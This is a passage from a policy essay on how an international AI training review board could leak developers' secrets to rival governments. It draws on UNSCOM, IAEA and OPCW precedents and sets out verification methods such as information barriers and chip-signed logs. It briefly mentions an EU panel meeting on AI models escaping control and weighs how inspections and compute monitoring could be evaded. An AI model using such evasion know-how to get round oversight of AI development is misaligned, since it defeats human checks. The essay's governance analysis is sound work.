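Where inspection exposes too much, Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do with a technology instead of whether they have it. They concede that other states could then respond only after the damage was done. That approach would not satisfy supporters of a halt, who want to prevent dangerous systems from existing.

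### What rivals can already find elsewhere

Much of the science is public. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than researchers from any other pair of countries. Some developers also release their models for anyone to download. A request for a model like DeepSeek-R1 would be much less useful to a rival once the model was released, although the training data and code might stay secret. Other developers publish far less. Scher and colleagues could find confident estimates of training computation for only some leading models, so a figure in an official file could give a rival information it lacked.

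Hiring can transfer knowledge that never appears in a paper or a form, such as which ideas failed and why. Companies have long moved expertise across borders by hiring. Microsoft opened a research institute in China in 1998, and Bucknall and colleagues note that its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded 01.AI, a leading Chinese developer. An engineer who changes jobs can explain a method and help make it work, which is more than a reader could get from a short form. But a government cannot count on the right engineer wanting to move when it needs them.

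A thief could gain more by taking the finished model. In September 2024, Belfield judged that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. None could therefore be expected to stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees, let alone a capable government. Companies may have improved since. If they have not, a rival that can steal the model has little need for a description of it, though it might still want advance notice of the next one.

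Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, is cheaper and needs no break-in. It can copy some of a model's abilities, but only once the rival can put questions to that model. It does not directly reveal how many chips the developer used or what the developer will build next. An exemption request would reach the board before training began. In the worked example, that is at least 90 days before there would be a finished model to steal or copy, and probably longer, counting the board's review and the developer's testing.

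Requests would also be more reliable than rumours, because an applicant could lose its permission if it lied. A rival that had heard about a large new data centre could use the request to confirm its size and learn its purpose. A rival short of chips would gain most from methods that save computation, while one with plenty might care more about the applicant's timetable and goals.

How much a request reveals also depends heavily on what the board asks for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates declarations of how an organisation uses its chips from declarations of which chips it owns. Declarations of use would contain a developer's core secrets, its models and algorithms. Declarations of ownership would be less useful to competitors, although an enemy could use them to choose targets. Baker and colleagues are fairly relaxed about that risk,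 since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. But both could deter an attack with nuclear weapons, which many countries with data centres don't have.

A board that collected only a short form would mostly hold plans, which lose much of their value within a year or so. If it collected all the code and data, as Scher and colleagues propose, it would hold almost everything a rival needed to repeat the run except the chips. Their draft would let officials read the material under supervision at the data centre. This would make the material harder to copy, but an expert could still remember the main idea.

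## How a seat on the board could be used to collect secrets

No training review board exists, so how a government might abuse a seat on one can only be inferred from what happened at UNSCOM, UNMOVIC and the IAEA. The comparison is imperfect, mainly because the Security Council imposed UNSCOM on Iraq, which had just lost a war and had no seat from which to watch the inspectors, while an AI board would probably have rivals reviewing each other's projects. Each government would have people on the board who might notice misconduct, and it could retaliate, but it would also have a reason to collect what secrets it could.

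Suppose an American developer asks to train a model on 100,000 chips for 90 days, and some of the board's experts are on loan from the Chinese government. (The example works equally well with the countries swapped.) China could learn about the request in five main ways: through support staff, its own experts, the questions those experts ask, computers it lends to the board, or the pattern of the board's votes and delays.

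### Receipt and assignment

Before a reviewer saw the file, clerks would log it, system administrators would store it and translators would put it into Chinese. Outside specialists might see it too, since Belfield suggests having independent risk assessors comment on a developer's safety case. An administrator could probably open every request, while a reviewer might see only a few a year.

UNSCOM had trouble with people in jobs like these, such as the interpreter who reportedly spied for Iraq and the American technicians who reportedly hid antennas in its camera system to intercept the Iraqi army's communications. According to CBS News, the Washington Post said the technicians had also rigged UNSCOM's office space. At an AI board, the target would be the board's own files, so a dishonest administrator would not need hidden equipment. But the board might have more control over hiring than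 UNSCOM, which depended on donated equipment and borrowed staff. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would fund its technical body through compulsory contributions from the United States and China.

The board would then have to find reviewers who could understand the request. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom probably hundreds are critical to the most advanced models. Many qualified reviewers would therefore have worked for the applicant's competitors or hope to work for them.

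A reviewer on loan from a government could tell that government what the file contained. According to the NZ Herald, Åke Sellström, a Swede who had been an UNSCOM inspector, said on Swedish television before UNMOVIC entered Iraq that some of his colleagues had probably spied for their governments. He said one had made too many copies of documents, and others had gone to their embassies at night, although they were not really allowed to. These were suspicions, and the report names nobody. If he was right, a UN contract did little to deter spying. In *Shifting Priorities*, a 2000 interview with Arms Control Today, Ekéus said that UNSCOM's staff had exactly the same contractual obligations as other UN field staff, even though governments had lent many of them.

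A government may not need a spy if it lends an inspection body enough staff. Britain's defence secretary told Parliament that about 220 of his ministry's staff had served with UNSCOM since 1991, according to the official record, Hansard (1999). Even if they all kept their pledges, they brought home a good deal of general knowledge about Iraq and the inspections. UNSCOM also gave London some information officially. In 1992 a Foreign Office minister declined to discuss in detail "the information given to us by UNSCOM" (Hansard, 1992).

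A reviewer could collect a secret just by reading that a certain training method works and remembering it. This would be harder to notice than an inspector photocopying papers or visiting an embassy, which colleagues could see. The Americans on the board might know which files the Chinese reviewer had read, and could watch for the same method in later Chinese models, but they would struggle to prove where it came from because separate groups of researchers often have the same idea.

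### Questions to the applicant

Reviewers would ask the developer questions, and some of the answers would be useful to their own governments. Suppose the developer writes in the file that it will split the run between two data centres. A reviewer might ask how the two will exchange data. The answer could help the reviewer judge whether the developer might secretly add a third site, but it could also help Chinese engineers trying to link their own data centres.

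Ekéus described similar pressure at UNSCOM. According to The Irish Times' *America ‘exploited’ UN Iraq arms inspectors*, he said the United States wanted to know where Saddam Hussein was, how Iraq's security services were organised and how strong its conventional forces were. He did not think this had been a problem in the first few years, and he was unclear about which incidents had happened under him and which under Butler.

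UNSCOM's mandate did not cover Iraq's conventional army, so a firm chairman could refuse to ask about it. The head of an AI board would find it harder to rule questions out, because almost any detail of a training run bears on what the model will be able to do. A developer would also find it harder to refuse requests than Iraq, which often turned inspectors away, because the developer wants the board's permission. Under the draft agreement, the technical body could ask for any further documents about a run and could reject the run if its staff did not get enough access.

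Questions can also reveal what the person asking them knows. A Chinese reviewer who immediately spots the weak point in an unusual method may have seen someone try it in China, and the Americans would notice. Ekéus thought that China had kept its missile experts away from UNSCOM for a similar reason.

Governments can be open about valuing this kind of insight. In July 2026, former American officials said that Washington would learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities through AI safety talks (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

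### Outside analysis

If the reviewers doubted the developer's account of earlier training, they could repeat part of it. The developer would hand over the code and data for that part, and the board would run them on other chips and compare the results. Scher and Thiergart (2024) explain in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that this requires a data centre that all parties trust not to leak, which they call "a tall order".

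A board without such a data centre would have to borrow one, probably from a member state, few of which have enough suitable chips. The owner of the machines could then copy whatever ran on them. UNSCOM took a similar risk when it sent its radio recordings abroad for decoding. According to the NZ Herald, Sellström said that information from the eavesdropping had clearly fallen into the wrong hands, such as the American and Israeli militaries.

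Unlike UNSCOM after March 1998, an AI board could keep the original material and have a second country repeat the test, which would make it harder for one host to mislead the board about the result. But the second country could also copy the code. The code would be easier to exploit than Iraq's radio traffic was, because it would have to work for the test to succeed.

### Deliberation, decision and archive

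When the board met to discuss the request, members who had never opened the file would hear what the reviewers had found and could then brief their governments. This is roughly how Jack Straw got UNMOVIC's unfinished paper on Iraq's weapons. Unlike Iraq, which had no commissioner of its own to complain, the applicant's government would have a member on the AI board.

A government without a representative on the board could still learn from how long a review took, how members voted and which specialists the board called in. Iraq studied UNSCOM in a similar way. Charles Duelfer told Washington File (2002), an American government news service, that Iraq compiled detailed profiles of the inspectors and their expertise, and monitored their travel long before they arrived. If several missile engineers booked flights to the region in the same week, Iraq could guess that the inspection would concern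 missiles.

Some invented numbers illustrate how weak clues add up. Suppose one request in ten involves an important new training method. The board takes more than two months over 80 percent of these, but over only 20 percent of the others. A delay of more than two months then raises the probability of a new method from 10 percent to about 31 percent:

(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.31

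Suppose the board also calls in an outside expert on algorithms, which it does for 60 percent of requests with a new method and 10 percent of the rest. If the two clues are otherwise unrelated, the probability rises to about 73 percent:

(0.08 × 0.6) ÷ (0.08 × 0.6 + 0.18 × 0.1) ≈ 0.73

An observer who had never seen the file would have good reason to investigate the developer more closely. In practice the clues would overlap, since calling in an expert takes time, so the real figure would be lower.

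Iraq watched the inspectors to work out what to hide from them. An observer at an AI board would instead use the board to learn about somebody else's project, and the developer might never know.

The board would also have to store the file, even if it refused the request. Ekéus told Arms Control Today in 2000 that UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, was due to take over its assets and would have access to what its inspectors had learned. An AI board's files might likewise outlast the agreement that created the board. If the agreement collapsed, the United States and China would go back to competing, and someone would still hold a record of what both had planned to build.

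### A draft agreement that would share everything

By contrast, Article X of the draft by Scher and colleagues requires the technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives or generates, including declarations, reports, monitoring data, inspection results, registers and anything else relevant to compliance. The body "does not filter or withhold information" from either government. Its head would therefore have no choice about what to tell them, whereas UNSCOM's chairmen had at least some choice about what to tell Washington.

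Other countries would not have the same access. The draft's Executive Council, which initially consists only of the United States and China, may invite selected states to its discussions and give them sensitive information for those discussions. The United States and China would therefore automatically receive a French developer's request, but France would have no automatic right to see requests from American or Chinese developers.

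The technical body can pass on only what it holds, so officials might have to read the code and data at the data centre, where the draft requires a log of access and forbids inspectors from removing storage devices. But Article X, read literally, would entitle both governments to any copies of the model that the technical body had requested, including the finished version. The Chinese government could then obtain a model that an American developer had spent 90 days training.

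The draft gives several reasons for sharing so much. Scher and colleagues believe that the United States and China would each insist on checking compliance through their own analysis, and that two independent analyses would be more reliable than one. They also want the technical body to rely mainly on national intelligence services, because no agreement has ever required an international body to build an intelligence service as good as this one would need. Finally, they want both governments to keep as much autonomy as possible and to continue their existing intelligence work unhampered.

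However, the arrangement could discourage intelligence services and whistleblowers from sharing what they know. Suppose American intelligence finds a hidden data centre in China and tells the technical body. Article X would oblige the body to pass the tip to China, which could then move the chips and look for the source. Scher and colleagues want intelligence services to feel confident that the risk to their methods is minimal, but a service might well keep such a tip to itself. Whistleblowers would face a similar risk, because Article X includes a promise to protect their identities but also forbids the technical body to withhold information from the two governments they are most likely to be informing on. A final treaty would have to specify which rule takes priority.

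Open sharing does have advantages over covert use. The developer knows from the start who will read its file and can decide whether the run is worth the exposure. The two governments receive the same material, so neither gains a secret advantage over the other. They would also have less reason to plant an agent on the staff, although an agent could still look for code and data that officials had read but not copied.

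Letting governments read files under a published rule would also spare the board the sort of scandal that helped to discredit UNSCOM, because a government that follows the rule has not deceived anyone. Springer reported that after the camera story broke in 1999, Annan, Butler and Ekéus all worried that the charges against the United States could make future arms control agreements harder to verify. But the developer loses its secrets either way, and under the draft that loss is certain. Article X says that the information is to support verification, but sets no penalty for using it to improve a country's own models.

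### The case for letting rivals see

Some of what a rival learned might make everyone safer, because a government that knows what the other side is training has less reason to assume the worst and rush ahead. Bucknall and colleagues give the Open Skies Treaty as an example of rivals cooperating to reduce uncertainty. It let member countries fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to take pictures. The country being observed could inspect the plane before it took off or supply its own, and the treaty fixed the resolution of the sensors.

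The United States and China already seem to want some forms of warning. When they agreed on the channel for AI incidents, they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, argues that verification could give each country more confidence that the other was keeping its commitments, and so let them cooperate on a wider range of risks.

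According to Daley, this kind of warning would appeal to both sides only if they expected AI development to continue, doubted that a small lead could turn into lasting dominance, and thought that being surprised would hurt them more than hiding their work would help them. A side that thought it was about to win decisively would have little reason to disclose anything, though the side that was behind might welcome the information.

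There are also practical reasons to give rivals seats. The board would need people who could read a Chinese request and recognise a misleading answer, and many of them would be Chinese. China would also need to believe the board's decisions about American requests. Daley warns that a panel cannot create shared assurance if the parties distrust it or the way it looks after their information. If the board excluded Chinese experts from American files, it would be asking China to trust work it could not check, much as Washington did when it kept UNSCOM's intercepts from China, France and Russia.

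These are good arguments for letting rivals take part, but not for sharing everything with them. To be reassured, China would need to know the size and timing of the American run and whether it complied with the agreement, but not how the developer had cut its training costs. The Open Skies aircraft carried cameras of limited resolution for much the same reason. Scher and colleagues might reply that a reviewer cannot tell whether a run is safe without seeing the method, and for a new method they may be right.

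### Blocking a rival's run

A reviewer who had read the file could also do harm without revealing its contents. The draft agreement requires both American and Chinese inspectors to approve a run, and either side can refuse it or demand changes. The draft sets no deadline for their decision and does not require them to give reasons. Either government could also veto an exception the technical body grants to the ban on larger runs.

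The file would show which runs were worth blocking. If it listed the American model for March, and a Chinese company planned to release a similar one in May, the Chinese inspector could delay the American model by raising reasonable questions until June. Assuming a price of $2 an hour for each chip, leaving all 100,000 idle would also cost $4.8 million a day, though the developer could reduce the loss by using them for other permitted work.

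New methods would be especially vulnerable. The draft allows monitored training runs to use only techniques on an approved list, so a developer with a better technique would first have to get it added, and would probably have to explain how it worked. If the developer were American, China could veto the addition and then study the technique at home. The United States could do the same with a Chinese technique. Neither country could then lawfully use the technique in a monitored run, but only the developer's country would have paid to invent it.

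It would be difficult to prove that an objection was dishonest. Daley describes how Cold War opponents of a complete ban on nuclear tests used a real technical problem to argue against it. A country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Nobody knew how easy this would be in practice, so opponents assumed it would be easy and argued that any chance of cheating made a ban unacceptable. Daley expects some objections to AI monitoring to be political demands "masquerading as engineering requirements". A reviewer who wanted to stop a rival's training run could likewise ask for proof that the model would never help anyone make a biological weapon, which no developer could provide.

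Governments could also obstruct the board by fighting over who runs it. In January 2000 Annan nominated Ekéus to lead UNMOVIC, with strong American support, but the Security Council would not approve him and settled on Blix. The draft agreement would require the United States and China to agree on the technical body's head, so either could keep the post empty by refusing to agree. The two governments with the most to hide from this body would choose its head, whereas Iraq could complain about UNSCOM's chairmen but had no vote on them.

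The threat of retaliation might keep countries on the board from holding up exemption requests without good cause. If China did this to American requests, the United States could do the same to Chinese ones. The threat would work best if both countries filed about the same number of requests, because a country that filed five a year would risk much less than one that filed twenty.

This could easily lead to deadlock, with neither country approving anything. Supporters of a halt might not mind much, because a refused request leaves the ban in place. But the board would also block the medical and safety research that the exceptions were meant to allow, and it would still have all the files.

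## Rules on who sits on the board and what they see

A training review board has to show each file to someone, but it can restrict who those people are and how much they read, and it can set penalties for leaking. Older inspection bodies have tried most of these rules. To see how they would work for AI, suppose again that an American developer wants to train a model on 100,000 chips and the Chinese government wants to know how.

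### Refusing a reviewer

The IAEA's model for safeguards agreements (INFCIRC/153) lets a state object to individual inspectors. The Director General sends the state each proposed inspector's name, nationality, grade and qualifications, and the state has 30 days to accept or object. If it objects, it does not have to give a reason, and the agency must propose someone else. The state can also have an inspector removed after accepting them.

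At an AI board, Washington could use such a right to keep out a reviewer who had worked for a competitor, or one it suspected of reporting to Beijing. The right would not keep out a spy whom nobody suspects. A government can also use it to remove the inspectors who know its programme best. The IAEA thought it had lost such inspectors when Iran removed several experienced people in 2023. Under INFCIRC/153, the Director General can take the matter to the Board of Governors if repeated refusals would impede inspections, but the document does not specify how many refusals are too many.

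An applicant waiting for permission has little reason to abuse its right of refusal, because each refusal delays its own project. Once the run has started, refusals no longer cause that delay, and a government could keep inspectors out of the data centre for an entire 90-day run by taking the full 30 days to refuse each of three candidates. The board could prevent this by giving each government a fixed number of refusals and keeping a list of inspectors that government has already accepted.

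A state's power to refuse inspectors does not cover the clerks and system administrators who handle the same files. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* requires that a state get at least 30 days' notice before any employee of the OPCW, the chemical weapons watchdog, is cleared to see confidential information about that state. The state learns who these employees are, but the annex gives it no veto over them.

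### Who employs them, and where they go next

UNMOVIC put its inspectors on UN contracts so that they would answer to the UN. If an AI board did the same, governments would not control its reviewers' pay or promotion, and the board could dismiss anyone who broke the rules. A reviewer's home government could still apply pressure, because the reviewer would remain its citizen, might have family there, and would have a career to return to.

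Staff returning to outside jobs is a bigger problem for AI than it was for missiles. A reviewer who leaves for an AI company takes with her what she read about its competitors, and the company can probably pay her much more than the board did. OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last for their employment and five years afterwards. Most of what an exemption request contains would be out of date within five years. But no agreement can make an engineer forget that a competitor tried an idea and abandoned it. If she then avoided the idea herself, she would break no rule that anyone could enforce.

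### Two AI panels that already exist

The EU has a scientific panel that advises the AI Office, its regulator for the most capable models. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) allows the panel up to 60 experts. At least four-fifths must come from the EU or from Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, with no more than three from any one country in that group. The remaining places are open to any other nationality. The Commission's current list of 60 includes 11 people from elsewhere, among them American, British and Chinese nationals.

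During their two-year term, members may not work for an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare their interests, including any relevant interests of close family members. The regulation does not stop them from joining a developer the day after their term ends, although they remain bound by confidentiality.

The Commission publishes the members' names, CVs and declarations. This helps the public spot conflicts of interest, but it also gives foreign intelligence services information they would otherwise have to gather themselves, as Iraq did when it compiled profiles of the UN's inspectors.

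Membership does not in itself entitle an expert to see developers' secrets. A few members can get access to them for a particular task, as follows:

1. The Commission appoints a rapporteur, who leads the task, and two contributors.
2. The rapporteur gets permission from at least a third of the panel (20 members, if all 60 seats are full) to ask the AI Office for a developer's documents.
3. The rapporteur explains why the task is impossible without the documents and why the request covers no more than it needs to.
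4. The AI Office has two weeks to decide, taking trade secrets into account. If it agrees, the Commission may demand the documents from the developer.
5. The rapporteur promises to use them only for the stated purpose and describes how the three readers will protect them. The AI Office can still refuse access if it foresees a security risk.
6. The three read the documents through a secure system, for a limited time.

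The Commission's page on the panel, updated in November 2026, mentions a special meeting in October about AI models escaping control, but no request of this kind. Evaluations are a second route. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), members may evaluate models for the Commission, and the AI Act lets the Commission ask for source code in an evaluation. A few members could therefore see a great deal. The only penalty listed in the regulation for breaking confidentiality is dismissal from the panel.

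The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025, has a much easier job. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. They assess existing research and have no power to demand a developer's documents, so they do not see secrets. American and Chinese scientists can therefore serve together without much risk to either country's companies.

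The EU's procedure is the better model for a training review board, but it relies on the AI Office to decide who sees what. The United States and China have no common regulator that both would trust to make that decision.

### How many people should read a file

The argument for showing each file to only three people is partly arithmetic. If each reader has a probability p of reporting to a government, and the readers decide independently, the probability that at least one of n readers does so is:

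1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each reader independently has a 5 percent chance of leaking, the probability of at least one leak among 15 readers is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54 percent. With three readers, it is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent.

Suppose one of the board's 15 members is certain to report to a government, and the board picks three members at random to review each file. That member will see, on average, a fifth of the files.

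The spy sees a fifth of the files on average, but how the board draws its panels affects how useful that fifth is. If the American developer files five linked requests over a year and the board draws a new panel for each, the spy has a 67 percent chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.8⁵), but only about one chance in 3,000 of seeing all five. If the same three people handle all five, the spy has a 20 percent chance of seeing them all and otherwise sees none. Fresh panels hide the developer's capability roadmap better, since no single reader is likely to see the whole series. A single panel is better if several of the files describe the same valuable new method, because only three people learn about it.

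The formula applies to finding problems as well as to leaking secrets. If each reader has a 30 percent chance of noticing that a proposed run is dangerous, 15 readers have a 99.5 percent chance of catching it, while three will miss it about a third of the time. Cutting the number of readers to reduce leaks is therefore a very bad trade for anyone who supports a halt because a single bad run could be catastrophic.

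Random draws also waste expertise. If only two of the 15 members understand an unusual training method, a random panel of three will include at least one of them 37 percent of the time. The board would probably choose the specialists instead, but then the same two people would read every request that used the method, and a foreign intelligence service would know whom to approach.

### When a government directs its nationals

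The 54 and 14 percent figures are based on the assumption that each reader makes a separate decision, but a government can make one decision for all its nationals. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work. A government doesn't need such a law, though. Scott Ritter suspected that Americans were spying inside UNSCOM and did not tell his chairman, because he was an American "above all else".

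Suppose that five of the 15 members are Chinese and that Beijing has told all five to report. The probability that a random panel of three includes at least one of them is:

1 − (10/15 × 9/14 × 8/13) ≈ 0.74

This is far from 14 percent. Coordination could lower the risk, since a government that decided against spying could keep all five honest. If there were only a 5 percent chance that Beijing would give the order, and nobody else leaked, the chance of a leak from any one file would be about 4 percent. But the Americans cannot observe whether Beijing has given the order. They would have to guess from its motives, and a government that is behind in AI has a strong motive to spy.

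The choice of panel then matters more than its size. Suppose the other ten members are five Americans and five people from third countries:

| Who reads the American file | Chance that a Chinese member sees it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 members | Certain | Everyone learns the secrets |
| One American, one Chinese member and one other | Certain | The panel looks fair but leaks every time |
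| Three members at random | 74 percent | The panel may lack the right expertise |
| Three members who are not Chinese | None | China has to trust people it may consider biased |
| Three members from third countries | None | Only five people are eligible |

Diplomats would probably first propose a panel with one member from each side. It would be good at catching errors but very poor at keeping secrets.

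### The price of shutting a rival out

A panel without Chinese members could still leak to China. Beijing could recruit a member from a third country, and on a small panel it would have only a few people to consider. Nationality is also a crude test of loyalty. Barring Chinese citizens would exclude an honest scientist who has lived abroad for 20 years, while still admitting a citizen of a neutral country who is in debt and might be open to bribery.

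Excluding Chinese members from American files would also create a political problem, because China would have to trust decisions it could not check, as most of the Security Council did with UNSCOM's radio intercepts. If China retaliated by excluding Americans from Chinese files, neither country's requests would be reviewed by the members with the strongest reason to look for a hidden danger.

Readers from third countries could also come under suspicion. Britain shares intelligence with the United States, so Beijing might treat a British reader as an American. Washington might similarly distrust a reader from a country that depends on Chinese loans.

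A nationality rule would be hard to fit into the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which would give both governments everything the technical body holds. One compromise would be to let everyone on the board see the purpose, dates and size of a training run, but let only a smaller panel read the training method. Chinese members could give the panel questions to ask about American runs and receive its conclusions, but not the developer's answers. I expect China would accept this only if American members faced the same limits on Chinese runs.

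### Leaving the file with the developer

A board can avoid losing sensitive files by leaving them at the inspected site. INFCIRC/153 lets a state ask the IAEA to read especially sensitive design information on the state's premises. The state does not have to send the agency a copy as long as inspectors can return to see the information again. The OPCW's annex similarly allows photographs and plans that inspectors need for only one plant to be kept locked up there.

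For AI, this would mean keeping the code and the description of the training method in a locked room at the American data centre. Nobody could steal them by breaking into the board's computers, and the board would have no archive of them if the agreement collapsed. Readers could still remember the main idea. The developer could also alter the documents between visits, so the board would want its own seal on the cabinet. The developer would also see who came to read, how long they stayed and which pages they asked for.

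The OPCW also tries to store information in a form that does not directly identify the plant it came from. This works when there are thousands of chemical plants. But very few organisations could ask to use 100,000 chips, so anyone reading the file could work out which one it was about, even if the file used a code name.

Managed access also limits what inspectors see inside buildings. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a "challenge inspection" of another member's site at short notice. The inspected state may put away sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and have inspectors choose a random sample of rooms to inspect. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the inspectors' concern another way. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so these rules have been little tested in a real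 dispute.

Random sampling could work quite well in a data centre. If a developer were using 5 percent of its racks for a forbidden run, inspectors who checked 50 racks at random would have about a 92 percent chance of picking at least one of them. But they would also have to recognise that it was being used for the forbidden run. Covering a machine does little to hinder a chemical inspection if inspectors can tell what it is making from a sample taken from the pipe beside it. Racks of AI chips look the same whatever they are computing, so inspectors would need to see the software, which the developer wants to cover more than anything else.

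### What governments receive

Requiring inspectors to keep information secret is of limited use if their organisation passes it on. INFCIRC/153 forbids the IAEA to give what it learns to any state, organisation or person, except staff who need it for their safeguards duties. The Board of Governors may also receive specific information, but only as far as the agency needs this to do its job. The board consists of governments, so Iran's complaint that its enemies read the agency's reports has some merit.

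The OPCW (2017) makes a similar exception in its confidentiality policy. No employee has a right to see confidential information merely because of seniority, but every member state has an "unquestionable need to know" whatever it requires to be sure that the others are complying. Members therefore routinely receive one another's declarations. They must protect this information and, if asked, tell the OPCW how they have handled it and name the people who have seen it.

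An AI board could copy that last rule, so that the United States could ask which Chinese officials had read a summary of the American file. The rule would help an honest government be careful about who reads the summary, but a dishonest one would leave its intelligence service off the list.

### Logs and leak investigations

The OPCW's policy requires a permanent record each time an employee opens a confidential file. Staff log on and off individually so that nobody can use a colleague's name. Auditors from a separate office check that the system works. A log like this discourages browsing and gives investigators a list of suspects. Small panels have another advantage here, because it is easier to question three people than 15.

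The OPCW had to investigate a serious leak in 2019. That May a website published an internal engineering assessment of two cylinders from Douma, the Syrian town where a suspected chemical attack had killed more than 40 people the year before. Reuters reported that the leak fuelled a Russian-backed theory that the attack was staged.

The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) describes an inquiry in which outside investigators interviewed 29 people and went through emails and other electronic records. They concluded that two former inspectors had broken the rules. Inspector A had written the assessment with help from university professors, against his team leader's instructions. He gave the professors a USB drive that he said held only public information, but the investigators found documents and images on it in the OPCW's most sensitive category.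 He had also shown the assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it. Inspector B had kept discussing confidential details of the case with staff after leaving the organisation.

Inspector A had earlier been assigned to inventory the most sensitive material on the cylinders. Need-to-know rules could not have kept him away from it, and a log would have shown only that he was doing his job.

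After about seven months, the investigators still could not determine who had given the document to the website. Both men refused to cooperate, and Inspector A would not name the colleagues he had shown it to. An AI board might face leaks that are harder to investigate. In this case the document was public, and the investigators knew roughly when it had appeared and had a physical drive to examine. If a Chinese reviewer described an American training method to a colleague over dinner, there would be no document, and the Americans might not suspect anything until a similar model appeared a year later.

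The case also shows how secrecy rules can conflict with dissent. The two men disputed the OPCW's findings on Douma, and some people regard them as whistleblowers. One of them, Brendan Whelan, appealed against his censure to the International Labour Organisation, whose judges hear employment disputes at international bodies. According to Al-Bab (2026), a website about the Middle East that rejects the theory that the attack was staged, the judges found that the OPCW had not followed due process and awarded Whelan €20,000. A reviewer who believed that an AI board was about to approve a dangerous run would need a safe way to object, or strict secrecy might suppress the kind of warning the board exists to produce.

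### Penalties

The OPCW can discipline current staff, and it can censure former employees, refuse to rehire them and take away benefits such as money from their staff savings fund. These penalties are small compared with what a rival company or government might pay for a major training method. In a serious case, the Director-General can also waive a person's legal immunity so that a national court can try them, but the policy first requires proof of who was responsible and what damage resulted.

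The rules are weaker still when a government is behind the leak. That government must help with the inquiry and take "appropriate legal action" at home, and the Director-General may bring the matter to the Executive Council. A commission of 20 people, four from each region of the world, can mediate between a government and the OPCW. Its recommendations are not binding, though two governments in dispute can agree in advance to accept its ruling. The convention also exempts the OPCW from liability for leaks by its staff, so a company whose secret they leaked could not expect compensation from the organization.

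A training review board could adopt tougher penalties, such as suspending a government's access to other countries' files after a proven leak. But in the draft by Scher and colleagues, the council in charge would at first consist only of the United States and China, so either government would have a say in its own punishment if it stole a secret.

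## Technical ways to check a training run without revealing it

Even with secrecy agreements and small panels, someone reads the file and may remember it. A machine could instead read the secret and give the reviewers only an agreed result, such as yes or no. Nuclear scientists designed equipment like this for warheads, and AI researchers are trying to do something similar for training runs.

### The information barrier in warhead inspection

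Suppose Russia agrees to dismantle 100 warheads, and American inspectors want to know whether the sealed containers in front of them hold real ones. A radiation detector could help, because plutonium gives off gamma rays at characteristic energies. But the full readings would also reveal the exact make-up of the plutonium and something about the weapon's design. An information barrier sits between the detector and the inspectors, and works roughly like this:

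1. The two sides agree on what counts as evidence of a warhead. For example, the container must hold plutonium, the plutonium must be weapons-grade, and there must be more than a set amount of it.
2. They agree on a design for the detector and a simple computer to read it. The computer has no network connection and loses its memory when the power goes off.
3. The host builds several identical copies. The inspectors pick some at random to take apart, and the host uses one of the others. Rigging a copy is risky because the host cannot predict which ones the inspectors will open.
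4. The inspectors try the machine on ordinary radioactive samples to make sure that it can show a red light as well as a green one.
5. The host places the sealed container in front of the detector. The computer compares the readings with the agreed limits, shows a green or red light, and erases the readings.

The limits have to be loose, since a minimum close to the true mass of plutonium would give that mass away.

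Both sides also have to trust the machine. The host worries that it contains a hidden transmitter, and the inspectors worry that it will show a green light whatever is in the container. The inspectors would most like to examine the machine after it has measured a warhead, but that is when the host least wants them to touch it. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such a system from 1996 to 2002 but never put it into routine use. Even a reliable green light would mean only that the container held enough plutonium of the right kind, so plutonium that had never been in a warhead could also pass.

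*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that experts can check physical measurements like these against objective standards, but that AI has no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes in advance. Chips draw power, but *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) finds that power readings alone are a weak check on hidden computation. Most proposals for AI therefore rely on evidence from the developer's own computers and a way to catch a developer that falsifies it.

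### Records signed by the chips

An AI chip could log its work and sign the log with a secret key stored inside it. Reviewers could then confirm which chip produced the log and that nobody had altered it. If the American developer trained its model on 100,000 chips for 90 days, software could add up the logged operations and report to the board only that the total was below an approved limit of, say, 7 × 10^26. The board would not see the code, the data or the exact total.

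It would have to trust whoever designed and made the chips, and anyone who could get at the keys. Scher and Thiergart warn that someone who extracted a chip's key could make it report a false location, and a thief could forge a work log the same way. China would have reason to doubt logs from chips that an American company designed. *If you can't trust then verify* describes how researchers hid a malicious change in a chip by altering only the chemical treatment of its silicon. The change left the circuit's layout intact, so an ordinary optical inspection would have missed it.

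Some of the necessary features, such as a start-up check that blocks unapproved software, are already common, but Baker and colleagues say that the approach has unsolved technical problems and that governments may need to replace insecure chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares how ready various mechanisms are with how useful they would be for a treaty. The most useful ones mostly need more research or are speculative, and those that governments could deploy now would help little. Signed logs also don't cover chips that the developer has never declared.

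### Re-running samples in a sealed room

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a system that does not need a chip both sides trust. It relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints of files. Changing a single bit of a file changes its hash completely, but the hash does not reveal what the file contains. In the simplified version that *If you can't trust then verify* describes, the check works as follows:

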